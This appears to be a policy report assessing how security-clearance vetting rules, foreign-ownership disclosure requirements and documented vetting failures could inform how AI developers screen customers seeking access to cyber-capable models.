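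In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed a rule that would make many contractors disclose their owners and foreign ties, even if their work is unclassified, and mitigate the risk of foreign control where necessary, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). These requirements have historically covered only classified contracts, and the proposal could extend them to some commercial ones, according to Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026). The proposal is a closer precedent for AI developers than the existing rule because their customers usually don't handle government secrets.

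### Whether companies carry out the checks

A rule about ownership has little effect unless the people responsible for applying it do so. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports a 2010 and 2011 experiment on businesses that set up companies for clients. International standards require that the authorities be able to trace a company to its owner, which in practice depends on these businesses collecting proof of identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, requesting a company and asking which identity documents they would need to supply. They randomly assigned the type of customer each provider heard from. Some emails came from a harmless-looking customer in a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. Others came from a consultant on government procurement in a country with a reputation for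 corruption, or from a consultant to Muslim charities who had ties to a country associated with terrorism.

Of the providers who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for none at all. The corruption profile made almost no difference to how often providers offered a company without requiring identification. In the international sample, they did so for 8.7% of the harmless inquiries and 8.9% of the corruption-risk inquiries. The terrorism profile lowered the figure to 5.4%. Providers also asked for certified identity documents less often from both risky profiles than from the harmless customer, partly because fewer providers answered the risky inquiries.

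Many providers never replied, and some might have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers sent a harmless question to providers who had ignored every earlier email. Outside the separate US sample, 91% ignored this question too, so most of the silence was not a response to risk.

Contrary to what most policymakers expected, untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries. A customer would have needed to approach about 25 providers in tax havens, on average, to get an offer of one, but only about 8 in rich countries. Several countries that regulated these businesses had nearly perfect records. In the United States, which did not regulate them, mentioning the tax authority's disclosure rules reduced offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. This suggests that enforcement changes behavior, which matters for AI developers because no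 regulator examines how well they vet users.

A repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that the share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so this small rise may not reflect a real change. Governments had introduced many new ownership rules between the rounds, but the researchers could find no practical benefit from them. The new public registers did not verify what companies entered (the British one listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven), and the researchers suggest this may be one reason.

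Banks face stricter supervision, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that they responded only slightly to risk. The researchers incorporated a dozen companies in places with different reputations for corruption, terrorism and tax evasion, then sent 5,000 banks more than 15,000 emails asking about accounts. They also varied the companies' stated business from $500,000 to $30 million, but the prospect of higher fees did not affect the banks' answers.

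The banks' replies were often incomplete too. According to early results in ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of those that requested further documents did not say the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. A company could have met such a request with the papers of any employee who represented it.

These results cover only banks' first replies to an email. Banks may ask harder questions before opening an account, so the experiment does not measure how many risky companies would eventually have opened one. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that about 75% of the banks had ignored a harmless inquiry sent beforehand, so the evidence comes from a minority. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks look much more closely at risky customers from the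 start. The researchers favor the explanation that large organizations answer new customers by routine. If so, better criteria would not help much unless reviewers had the time and authority to depart from the routine.

### What carries over to model access

An AI developer could adopt the question of control with few changes. The developer could ask a testing firm who owns it, who can appoint its directors and who its main lenders are, and request documents that support the answers. Most small firms have few owners, so an honest applicant could answer with little effort. The European approach suits this purpose better than the American one because a developer cares who can give the firm orders and has little interest in who receives its dividends. The developer could also copy the exemption for listed companies and concentrate on private firms that want offensive capabilities.

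The FOCI review needs more adaptation. It treats any non-American interest as foreign, which makes sense for protecting American secrets. But Anthropic deliberately gave Mythos Preview to organizations abroad too, and this standard would count a French hospital's security team as under foreign control. A developer needs to know only whether it would refuse the person or government behind an applicant if they applied directly. Mitigation could still help in doubtful cases. For example, a developer might admit a firm on condition that only named staff use the model and that the parent company gets neither logins nor outputs. But it would usually have to trust the firm to comply, because it has no equivalent of the DCSA to supervise the arrangement.

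Developers could also copy the experiments. Anthropic or OpenAI could commission an outside team to submit invented applications with different levels of apparent risk and see which ones the company's reviewers approve or question. This would be fairly cheap and would produce evidence about the criteria in use, which neither company has published so far.

Even a perfect identity check would reveal little about what an applicant intends to do. Somebody with a real passport and no criminal record may be planning a first crime, and an employee who was honest when hired can later sell what they find. Knowing a user's identity is mostly useful later, because it makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new account and gives investigators somebody to question. This probably deters people who have a career to lose and live where the police might act, but it would deter hackers much less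 if they work for a government that will protect them.

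## The thirteen clearance factors and which of them fit model access

Clearance adjudicators judge how a person has behaved, using 13 guidelines. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy across the US government, published them in *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as SEAD 4. An AI developer could adopt any of the guidelines, but ODNI wrote them for Americans who guard their own government's secrets, and several fit software customers poorly.

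### From questionnaire to decision

*The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide from the research organization RAND, describes the steps after an employer sponsors a candidate. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, and the agency runs quick checks of identity, credit and police databases. An investigator then verifies the answers, searches further records and may interview the candidate, their references and other contacts. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the initial investigation for a high-risk position took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, not counting the adjudication that follows.

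The adjudicator reads the file and applies the guidelines. Each guideline consists of a concern, a list of conditions that could disqualify a candidate, and a list of conditions that mitigate the concern. For example, unpaid tax can disqualify a candidate, but keeping to an agreement with the tax authority can mitigate the concern.

When officials cannot approve a defense contractor's employee, the case can go to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which publishes its decisions without applicants' names. The government must produce evidence for any fact the applicant disputes, and the applicant must then explain or mitigate the facts that count against them and bears the final burden of persuasion (Borgstrom, 2025, *ISCR Case No. 24-02486*).

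Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator also considers nine factors that apply to any conduct:

- how serious it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were doing
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have since changed
- their motive
- whether someone could use it to put pressure on them
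- how likely it is to happen again

The guidelines contain no scores or weights, so each decision depends heavily on judgment. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects.

Adjudicators may approve a candidate only if access is "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Under this rule, they refuse more trustworthy people but approve fewer who would misuse their access. That tradeoff makes sense when another candidate can fill the job, but less so for a hospital's security team, because refusing the team access to a model leaves the hospital's systems less protected. A developer could reasonably apply the rule to offensive work on power grids and be more lenient with people who want to analyze malware.

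Adjudicators can also approve someone on condition of extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial reports. A developer could do the same, for example by admitting a doubtful applicant to a lower tier.

*Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) tells candidates that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. That is nearly true, but a law called the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and allows no waiver. For the most sensitive categories of information, it also bars anyone who served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, unless the agency grants a waiver.

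The 2017 guidelines are still in force. Harvey applied them on June 29 in *ISCR Case No. 25-00531* (2026). The federal government's recent rescheduling of medical marijuana did not change them, and clearance holders still may not use the drug, according to Arnold & Porter's *Any re leaf for security clearance holders and applicants* (2026). In April, however, the government began rolling out a single questionnaire to replace three forms it had used for over 30 years.

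### A verdict on each guideline

To fit model access, a clearance factor should bear on how someone would use a cyber-capable model or protect their access to it, and a developer should be able to learn the relevant facts without prying far into private life.

| Guideline | Concern in a clearance case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for acts against the country | Drop | Many legitimate users are not American; sanctions lists and criminal records cover terrorism and sabotage |
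| B. Foreign influence | Foreign contacts or interests that expose someone to pressure | Adapt | Ask who directs the work, pays for it or receives the results |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that favor another country | Drop | Has no meaning for a user who is a citizen of that country |
| D. Sexual behavior | Crime, poor judgment or exposure to blackmail | Drop | Very intrusive, with little bearing on computer misuse |
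| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially during vetting | Adapt | Keep the duty to answer truthfully; drop the catch-all provisions |
| F. Financial considerations | Debt that tempts people into crime; unexplained wealth | Adapt | Count fraud and ignore ordinary debt |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Poor judgment and self-control | Drop | Little bearing on deliberate misuse |
| H. Drug involvement | Impairment and disregard for the law | Drop | Little bearing on misuse, and drug laws differ between countries |
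| I. Psychological conditions | Impaired judgment or reliability | Drop | Requires medical records and a clinician |
| J. Criminal conduct | Evidence of any crime, even without a conviction | Adapt | Count computer crime, fraud and extortion |
| K. Handling protected information | Deliberate or careless breaches of confidentiality | Keep | Users will hold exploits and details of clients' weaknesses |
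| L. Outside activities | Other work that conflicts with security duties | Adapt | Ask about sales of exploits and work for governments |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into computer systems or misusing them | Keep | Closest to the misuse that a developer wants to prevent |

Dropping six guidelines means screening less for vulnerability to blackmail, which several of them partly address. A criminal or a spy could in principle blackmail a tester into misusing a model. But a developer would have to examine the private lives of all its applicants to find the few who are vulnerable, and could still miss most of them. Limiting what an account can do and monitoring how its owner uses it also work against a user acting under pressure.

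### Computer misuse and protected information

Guideline M covers people who enter a computer system without authorization, use one system to break into another, or lock others out. A past intrusion does not always rule out a clearance. Under an earlier version of the guidelines, Rivera (2011) granted one to a 28-year-old penetration tester in *ISCR Case No. 10-08384*. In his late teens, he had entered seven strangers' computers through malicious programs that were already on them. In 2008 he cracked the encryption key of a neighbor's wireless network but never used the network. He had also illegally downloaded software and music worth tens of thousands of dollars.

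He told investigators about all this himself. One agency revoked his interim top secret clearance, but Rivera decided in his favor a year and a half later. By then he had gone three years without another incident, trained in the legal rules of testing, and begun teaching younger colleagues to avoid his mistakes. A developer that rejected everyone with such a history would lose some good defenders, since people commonly enter the profession out of curiosity about other people's systems.

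Borgstrom's case looks more trivial but is more worrying in one respect, because a systems administrator with legitimate access turned it against people when he was angry. About six times, he changed the password of a co-worker who he felt had insulted him, so that the co-worker could not log in again without coming to him for help. He was at least 38 at the time and knew that he was breaking the rules. Borgstrom refused the clearance under Guideline M alone, although the co-workers had suffered only inconvenience and delay. A trusted-access user could misuse a model in the same way, with far more serious results.

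A developer would probably never have learned what he had done. He had no criminal record for it, his employer had never formally disciplined him, and his two references praised his integrity and showed no sign of knowing. He had answered "no" to the relevant question on his form. The facts came out when a government investigator interviewed him.

Guideline M also covers very minor offenses. In the case Harvey decided, the government objected that a young software engineer had connected unauthorized hardware to a work laptop during an internship and had taken the laptop out of the office. He had taken it on a trip to McDonald's and reported this himself when he got back. Harvey found the concerns mitigated. A developer should leave such matters to employers and count only unauthorized access, damage to systems and abuse of administrator rights. It could also copy the time limit in the clearance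 questionnaire, which asks about computer misuse in the past seven years. Convictions can reasonably count for longer, because a reviewer can check them.

Guideline K needs almost no change to fit model access. It already covers companies' proprietary information, and it applies to negligence as well as deliberate leaks. Trusted users will collect working exploits, descriptions of unpatched flaws and maps of clients' networks, so a history of leaving such material unprotected is highly relevant. Adjudicators can also count disclosures at conferences against an applicant, but security researchers often publish a flaw at a conference after giving the vendor time to repair it. A developer should ask whether the researcher broke a contract or a program's rules, rather than treat publication itself as a violation.

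Under the same guideline, an adjudicator can excuse an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly and it caused no known leak. This rule is worth copying because it would give a user whose login has been stolen a reason to tell the developer at once.

### Honesty, crime and debt

Guideline E is largely about honesty during vetting. A candidate who refuses to cooperate or to answer truthfully will normally lose the case, whatever the underlying facts. Harvey's engineer had mitigated the concerns about his drug use and the laptop, but he still lost under Guideline E, where the government alleged that he had falsified his form. He had reported using LSD once but left out about a year of marijuana use, which he said had not come to mind. In an older case, DOHA (2007) refused a clearance to a man who had taken software without paying for it, as Rivera's tester had, but had also concealed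 past drug abuse. The government objected to the drug abuse too, so the concealment alone may not have decided the case.

A developer should still require applicants to answer truthfully, but it would catch fewer lies than clearance investigators do. Investigators learned about one of the engineer's omissions from his friend, and developers don't interview applicants' friends. They can check an application against court records, company registers and published work, so they should mostly ask about things those sources would show. The questions also have to be clear. The engineer said he thought the one about information technology meant hacking, which is a believable mistake.

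The rest of Guideline E is riskier to copy. It lets adjudicators combine small concerns from several areas, none of which would justify a refusal alone, into a general finding of untrustworthiness. Government adjudicators do this under published rules and with a full investigation. A reviewer at a private company that has neither could use the same power to refuse almost anyone.

Under Guideline J, an adjudicator can count a crime that never led to a charge, if the allegation is credible. Investigators can test an allegation by talking to the people involved, but a developer usually can't. Because a competitor or former partner could easily invent an allegation, the developer should rely on convictions and the applicant's own admissions. It should also count only offenses that resemble the feared misuse, such as intrusion, fraud, identity theft and extortion, and leave out unrelated ones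 such as drunk driving. Foreign convictions need individual review because some governments prosecute their critics, or honest researchers who embarrass them. The mitigating conditions, including the passage of time, restitution and a good employment record, can stay the same.

Guideline F is the hardest of the five to judge. The theory is that people in financial trouble may do something illegal for money, and that unexplained wealth may come from crime. This applies to model access too, since working exploits can sell for large sums. But many people have debts, and almost none of them would sell an exploit to pay them off. Clearance officials have credit reports, tax information and an interview in which the candidate can explain. A developer that asked only for a credit report would see the debt without the explanation, and freelance researchers with irregular incomes would probably do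 worst. Fraud and embezzlement are different because they involve breaking someone's trust for gain, so the developer could count those and ignore ordinary debts.

### Nationality and foreign ties

Citizenship is not one of the 13 guidelines. Because candidates are normally US citizens already, Guidelines B and C deal with Americans who have ties abroad. Under B, adjudicators consider whether foreign relatives, business or property could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. They also consider the country involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Under C, they look for acts that favor another country over the United States.

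The government has become more tolerant of such ties. Under the 2005 guidelines, exercising any right of foreign citizenship after becoming an American was disqualifying, according to FEDCAS (2019), a clearance advice service. Since 2017, a second citizenship has not been disqualifying unless there is an actual conflict with national interests or an attempt to hide something. The 2017 revision also let clearance holders throughout the government keep foreign passports and use them within limits, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI updates foreign passport policy* (2017).

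There is still a serious case for counting foreign ties in decisions about model access. State-backed groups are among the most capable attackers, and foreign services recruit people who have useful access. Kyzer (2026) warns in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that these services now exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships. A government can also threaten a user's relatives who live under its control, and even an honest user may give in. Nationality is easy to check because it appears on the passport the applicant already shows.

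Export law may require a developer to know the nationality of customers who do certain kinds of work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article about AI companies' own staff, explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. The same reasoning may apply to customers, because a model's answers can sometimes contain controlled technology.

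Citizenship is weak evidence about a particular person, though. Nearly all citizens of any country are harmless, and a hostile intelligence service can send someone with an unremarkable passport or a stolen identity, as North Korea has done with its IT workers. A ban on certain nationalities would therefore stop honest applicants more reliably than spies.

The Commerce Department's June directive shows how much harm such a rule can do. According to Just Security, Anthropic cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees, because it had no way to screen users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so a lasting ban would have hurt American developers as well as their customers.

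Arms export law contains a compromise in section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control American weapons technology. The section applies to foreign organizations that receive this technology and employ people from other countries. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced it. Until then, companies in effect had to record their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. According to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), the State Department wanted to end this because it was burdensome and conflicted with foreign privacy and labor laws.

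The current version of eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (2026) lets an organization rely on security clearances from its own government. Otherwise, it must have its employees sign non-disclosure agreements and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These include regular travel to the country, a home there, business relationships, a salary from the country, and recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone.

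Nationality still matters a good deal. The rules presume a risk of diversion when an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China. Contact with a country's nationals can be enough, so an immigrant from China who phones her mother every week could be presumed a risk when her colleagues are not. Another exemption in the same section covers employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries or a few other allies, so citizenship alone still decides many cases. The standard is also vague. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the rules, describes it as discretionary and lets companies that are still unsure ask for guidance as a last resort.

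A developer deciding on model access could keep the parts of this test about money and control, and leave out travel and family. It would ask whether a foreign government or its agents pay the applicant, direct the work or will receive the results. As with company ownership, these ties would count against the applicant only if the developer would refuse access to that government itself.

Section 126.18 also makes the employer responsible for the screening. The employer must keep the records for five years and show them to US officials on request. Anthropic could add these questions to the background checks it already leaves to employers.

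Just Security recommends a substantive-contacts review for AI company staff who query unreleased models or run cyber evaluations. It would reserve factors adapted from SEAD 4 for the most sensitive roles, and suggests the strictest vetting for people who could disable a model's safeguards or move its weights (the files that contain the model). Customers can't do either, even when the developer has loosened some safeguards for them. By this standard, a contacts review would be enough for most customers who do offensive work, and many defensive users would need less.

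### One researcher under both systems

Dana, a hypothetical 33-year-old American, makes her living from bug bounties. At 18 she broke into a game company's server, for which she received a felony conviction and two years' probation. She lives in Ohio with her husband, a Brazilian citizen. She owes $28,000 in federal tax because she set nothing aside for it during two good years of bounty income. Eight months ago she agreed to a repayment plan, and she has made every payment since.

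Dana cannot seek a clearance as a freelancer, so suppose a defense contractor offers her a job and sponsors her. She has to report the conviction even though it is 15 years old, because the police section of the form goes back many years. Borgstrom's applicant used it in 2024 to report a felony charge from 1998. The break-in raises concerns under Guidelines M and J, but her age at the time and 15 years of lawful work since are strong mitigation. The Bond Amendment does not apply because she never went to prison. Rivera's tester was cleared despite more recent misconduct, though he had no conviction.

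Her marriage matters under Guideline B only if it increases the risk of foreign pressure. Marriage to a Brazilian with no government connections probably doesn't. If her husband were Chinese and his parents worked for the security services, the marriage could lead to a denial. The tax debt is her weakest point. The repayment plan counts in her favor, but eight months is a short record, and she cannot blame the debt on job loss or illness. She would probably get the clearance, perhaps on condition that she submit regular financial statements. A strict adjudicator could still refuse her because some doubt remained.

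| Fact | Under SEAD 4 | Under the adapted factors |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction at 18 | A concern under M and J, which age and time mitigate | Also a concern, which age, time and lawful bounty work mitigate |
| Brazilian husband | Reviewed under B; probably no obstacle | Not asked, unless he directs the work or receives its results |
| Tax debt | A concern under F, which the repayment plan partly mitigates | Not asked |
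| Truthful application | Essential | Essential |
| Probable result | Eligible, perhaps with financial reporting | Admitted for defensive work, and for exploits against targets that permit testing |

Under the adapted factors, Dana could also develop exploits because, unusually, a reviewer can check her authorization without relying on her word. Public bug bounty programs publish which systems researchers may test and how. The developer could limit her to those targets. At present, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would normally give an individual this kind of access.

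The adapted factors can also be stricter than the clearance factors. Suppose Dana sells some of the flaws she finds to a broker who will not name his customers. In a clearance case, this would probably count as an outside activity under Guideline L, and she could resolve the concern by stopping when officials told her to. For a developer, the sales would outweigh everything else in her file, because the model would help her find more flaws for unknown buyers. The developer should refuse her access to exploit development while the sales continue, even if she had no conviction and no debts.

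### Who should hold the facts

Clearance files contain intimate details. Harvey's decision quotes notes from the engineer's mental-health treatment that recorded how often he used cannabis. Driskill (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01209*, refused a clearance because of sexual behavior, psychological conditions and personal conduct. The applicant had, however, mitigated the concern about computer misuse, which is the one an AI developer would most need to know about.

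A developer that collected such facts would create a new security risk. An intelligence service that stole the database could use it to find skilled hackers with debts, medical problems or relatives abroad and try to recruit them. Applicants would also find it hard to refuse consent if their competitors were already using the model.

The law limits some of these checks. Just Security describes a California statute that applies when an employer hires an outside company to produce an investigative report on someone. The employer must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. The statute could apply to a Californian testing firm that checks its own staff, but a developer that vets customers would face different rules. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the statute can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because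 candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments.

The government could hold the sensitive information instead of the company. A presidential memorandum from June directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by helping them vet personnel. Just Security suggests that the government keep what it finds and give the company only a recommendation. This could also suit Specialized Access, where officials already review every application.

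It would suit thousands of ordinary testers less well. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the case inventory at DCSA, which carries out most clearance investigations, rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in a single quarter this year. American officials have few records on foreign testers, such as one in Lisbon. Politics could affect the results too. Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement demande à ses futurs employés des gages de loyauté* (2026) reports that US intelligence services now give great weight to applicants' political alignment when they hire. If officials judged model users the same way, a recommendation given without reasons would hide it.

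Most applicants could supply the evidence themselves. Police in many countries issue criminal-record certificates, which an applicant could show to an outside verification company. The company would tell the developer only whether the certificate lists a relevant offense. A bug bounty platform could confirm, with a researcher's consent, that they have not seriously broken its rules. The developer would then store a few answers and dates. It would need to know more only in cases like Dana's, where a reviewer has to weigh an old conviction against what came after it. The reviewer would need the court record, her explanation and her work history, but not her tax bill or her husband's passport.

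## How clearance vetting has failed

Clearance officials learn far more about a candidate than an AI developer could learn about a customer, yet they have still approved people who did great damage. Some failures began before an adjudicator opened the file, and others came years after the decision. A few of these failures are unlikely to affect an AI developer, but the developer is badly exposed to the rest.

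### Reports that nobody reviewed

Around 2010, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handled more than 2.2 million background investigations a year and paid private companies to do part of the fieldwork. The contract with one of these companies, USIS, required USIS reviewers to check every investigator's report before the company submitted a case, and to send back any report with gaps.

According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS submitted at least 665,000 cases, about 40% of its total, in which one or more reports had skipped this review. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing", and used a program that marked batches of reports as reviewed. They started with simple record checks, then dumped more complicated cases when managers needed more revenue. OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 per case, mostly on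 submission, so USIS earned as much when it skipped the review.

In April 2011, OPM's analysts noticed that a few USIS employees were releasing a suspicious number of reports. The file data also showed that many of the reports marked as reviewed had never been opened. USIS blamed software faults and kept releasing unreviewed reports for at least another 17 months. It paused the practice while auditors were in the building and avoided it for the types of cases that federal staff were likely to recheck. OPM had also hired USIS to do final reviews, so some of the other cases went back to the company for that step.

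Blake Percival, a former USIS director, filed the original lawsuit as a whistleblower. USIS and its parent company later settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that its claims remained allegations and that there had been no finding of liability.

The lawsuit alleges that USIS skipped reviews, not that it invented interviews, so the allegations are narrower than the company's reputation suggests. Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) notes that USIS had vetted both Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency files, and Aaron Alexis, who carried out the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. But Raymond's *Firm That Vetted Snowden In $30 Million Settlement With U.S* reports that the lawsuit was separate from the questions about Snowden's vetting. The complaint does not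 connect Alexis to a skipped review or estimate how many unsuitable people got through. The number may be small, because most candidates are harmless and an adjudicator still had to read each file.

A developer that leaves background checks to employers, as Anthropic does, is more exposed to this failure than OPM was. A testing firm that finds a problem loses a worker's access to the model, whereas USIS lost nothing when a candidate turned out to be unsuitable. Anthropic also receives only the firm's statement that it did the checks, while OPM received the reports and could examine the file data. Anthropic could ask a few firms each month for proof, such as confirmation from the screening company. It must choose the firms at random, because USIS employees could guess which cases federal staff would reread.

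A developer can protect its own reviews more easily. It can record whether a reviewer opened the evidence before approving an application, which is how OPM first caught the problem. It should also avoid judging reviewers mainly by how many applications they finish.

### Warnings that went no further

The authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts, in April 2023. He had shared secret documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat service Discord. He received 15 years in prison for keeping and sharing hundreds of pages of classified material, much of it top secret, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

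The Air Force's inspector general found that people in the leaker's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks. The warning was ambiguous, since someone who reads too much may only be curious. Reporting him could have damaged his career, and doing nothing probably seemed kinder.

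The original investigation probably could not have predicted the leaks, since someone who gets a clearance at around 20 has only a few years of adult life to investigate. Continuous vetting, the automated record checks that have replaced periodic reinvestigation, would probably not have helped much either, because police and credit databases don't record what a person reads at work.

A model provider can avoid part of this failure because its monitoring can flag a user who explores targets unrelated to their job. But someone still has to act on the alert, and the first explanation will often be innocent, as Teixeira's might have been.

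The provider also can't see what happens in the customer's office, but a co-worker may notice that a tester copies exploits to a personal laptop or boasts about them online. OpenAI requires organizations to report suspected unauthorized use, but a firm that reports its own employee may fear losing its contract. If the provider suspended the whole firm each time, other firms would learn not to report. Removing only the user involved, unless the firm itself was at fault, would encourage more reports.

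### A trusted manager who sold exploits

Peter Williams's case is the closest precedent for the misuse that AI developers fear, because he sold hacking tools. Williams, an Australian citizen, worked at Trenchant, which Otto describes as a specialized cybersecurity unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises exploits to customers including the Russian government.

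According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts under which the broker paid him in cryptocurrency for each initial sale and periodically for follow-on support. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million and said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams admitted that his employer lost $35 million. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025, and on February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods.

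The department's announcement does not mention what clearance he held. As an Australian, he would not normally have qualified for a full American clearance, though he may have had an Australian one or a limited American authorization. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well American adjudicators assess applicants, but much better evidence about what any initial check can miss.

If Williams had applied for access to a cyber-capable model before his first sale, he would probably have passed a check based on the adapted clearance factors. He came from an allied country and held a senior job at a respected company, and nothing in the Justice Department's account points to earlier crimes. The developer would have been right to ask whether he sold exploits or worked for a foreign government, but he could truthfully have answered no at that point, and he could have lied if asked again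 later.

A sanctions check would probably have found nothing either. The Treasury sanctioned the broker only on the day of the sentencing, after all eight sales.

He spent the proceeds on watches, jewelry, expensive holidays and property, which might have exposed him. A developer that drops most of Guideline F would miss that clue. The loss matters but is probably acceptable, because a general manager's luxury watch is weak evidence, and the developer would have to keep monitoring all its users' private spending to notice such purchases.

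Model access could make a similar betrayal worse. Williams had to steal what Trenchant's engineers had built, and he took eight components in three years. A user with the loosest safeguards could have a model build new exploits, although current models rarely succeed against fully patched software without hints. The requests would look like ordinary work because the user's job would be to build exploits, and the provider could not see the sale.

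Seniority is also a problem, because a general manager like Williams is the sort of person who would sign a firm's application and vouch for its staff. For the most dangerous permissions, a developer could require confirmation from two people who don't report to each other, and apply the same limits to executives as to junior testers.

The provider has one advantage over Trenchant. If an exploit turns up in an attack, the provider may be able to search its logs for the account that produced it, unless the customer is exempt from data retention. This would not prevent the first sale, but it might stop a scheme from lasting three years.

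### Unequal and inconsistent decisions

Vetting can also fail by treating similar people differently. In the RAND study *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues set out to examine how the process treats Black Americans. They could not measure any disparity because the government does not record race at any stage of the process, nor could they establish how many clearance holders belonged to each racial group.

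The study identifies ways bias might enter clearance decisions. Debt, drug offenses and criminal records all count against candidates, and all reflect wider racial inequalities in the United States. Adjudicators may also favor people who resemble them, or notice mainly the facts that support a first impression. Automated checks could reproduce either problem. These mechanisms are plausible, but the study has no data on how often they change a decision.

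The study also cites figures showing that racial minorities made up 26.2% of intelligence agency staff in 2018, compared with 33.0% of the civilian labor force in 2016. Clearance decisions could explain that gap, but so could recruitment or who chooses to apply.

PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center for personnel security, later obtained demographic data. Its *Selected Reports* summarizes the center's 2024 analysis of 437,162 people whose eligibility was under review and 42,962 involved in security incidents. Race, ethnicity and gender had statistically significant but weak relationships with the outcomes. Groups differed in how long adjudication took, how often they received a statement of reasons (the formal notice that the government intends to refuse or revoke a clearance), and how often the final decision went against them.

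With this many people, a gap of 0.2 percentage points in refusals could be statistically significant but make little practical difference. But a weak relationship can also mean a large difference for the people affected. Suppose adjudicators refused 3% of a group that made up a quarter of candidates and 2% of everyone else. The correlation between group and outcome would be only about 0.03, yet members of that group would be refused 50% more often. The summary gives no effect sizes and does not identify which groups did worse, so it is unclear which case is closer. The causes are also unclear. Adjudicators might treat the same facts differently for different groups, or the groups might differ in debts and arrests.

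Some errors are unrelated to demographics. Lawyers at DOHA, the office that hears contractors' clearance cases, reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons in a year and rejected 90 (almost 9%) as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The review caught these mistakes before the candidates had to answer. Presidents can also bypass the guidelines, and recent executive orders have removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials.

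Vetting by AI developers would also treat applicants unequally, though in different ways. The adapted factors leave out drug use and ordinary debt, two of the sources of unequal treatment that Piquado and colleagues identified, but still include criminal records. Developers also ask for certifications, conference talks and client references, which are easier to get in some countries and at some companies than at others. A reviewer may trust a certificate from a familiar American organization but hesitate over an equally good one from Nigeria.

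Developers could measure this without recording anyone's race. They could run a test with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name or country. They could also have a second reviewer check refusals before they are sent, as DOHA's lawyers do, and count how often that reviewer disagrees.

### Months of waiting

ClearanceJobs reported this autumn that the average contractor employee waits 243 days for a first top secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

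These figures look worse than earlier ones partly because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, a top secret clearance took 227 days and a secret clearance 156 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). GAO, the congressional watchdog, also found inaccurate timeliness figures for the third quarter of fiscal 2024, some caused by a DCSA calculation error.

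Faster investigations have moved the backlog to the next step, adjudication. In March, a DCSA official told the advisory committee that the agency had worked through so many pending investigations that adjudicators now had about 12,000 cases waiting.

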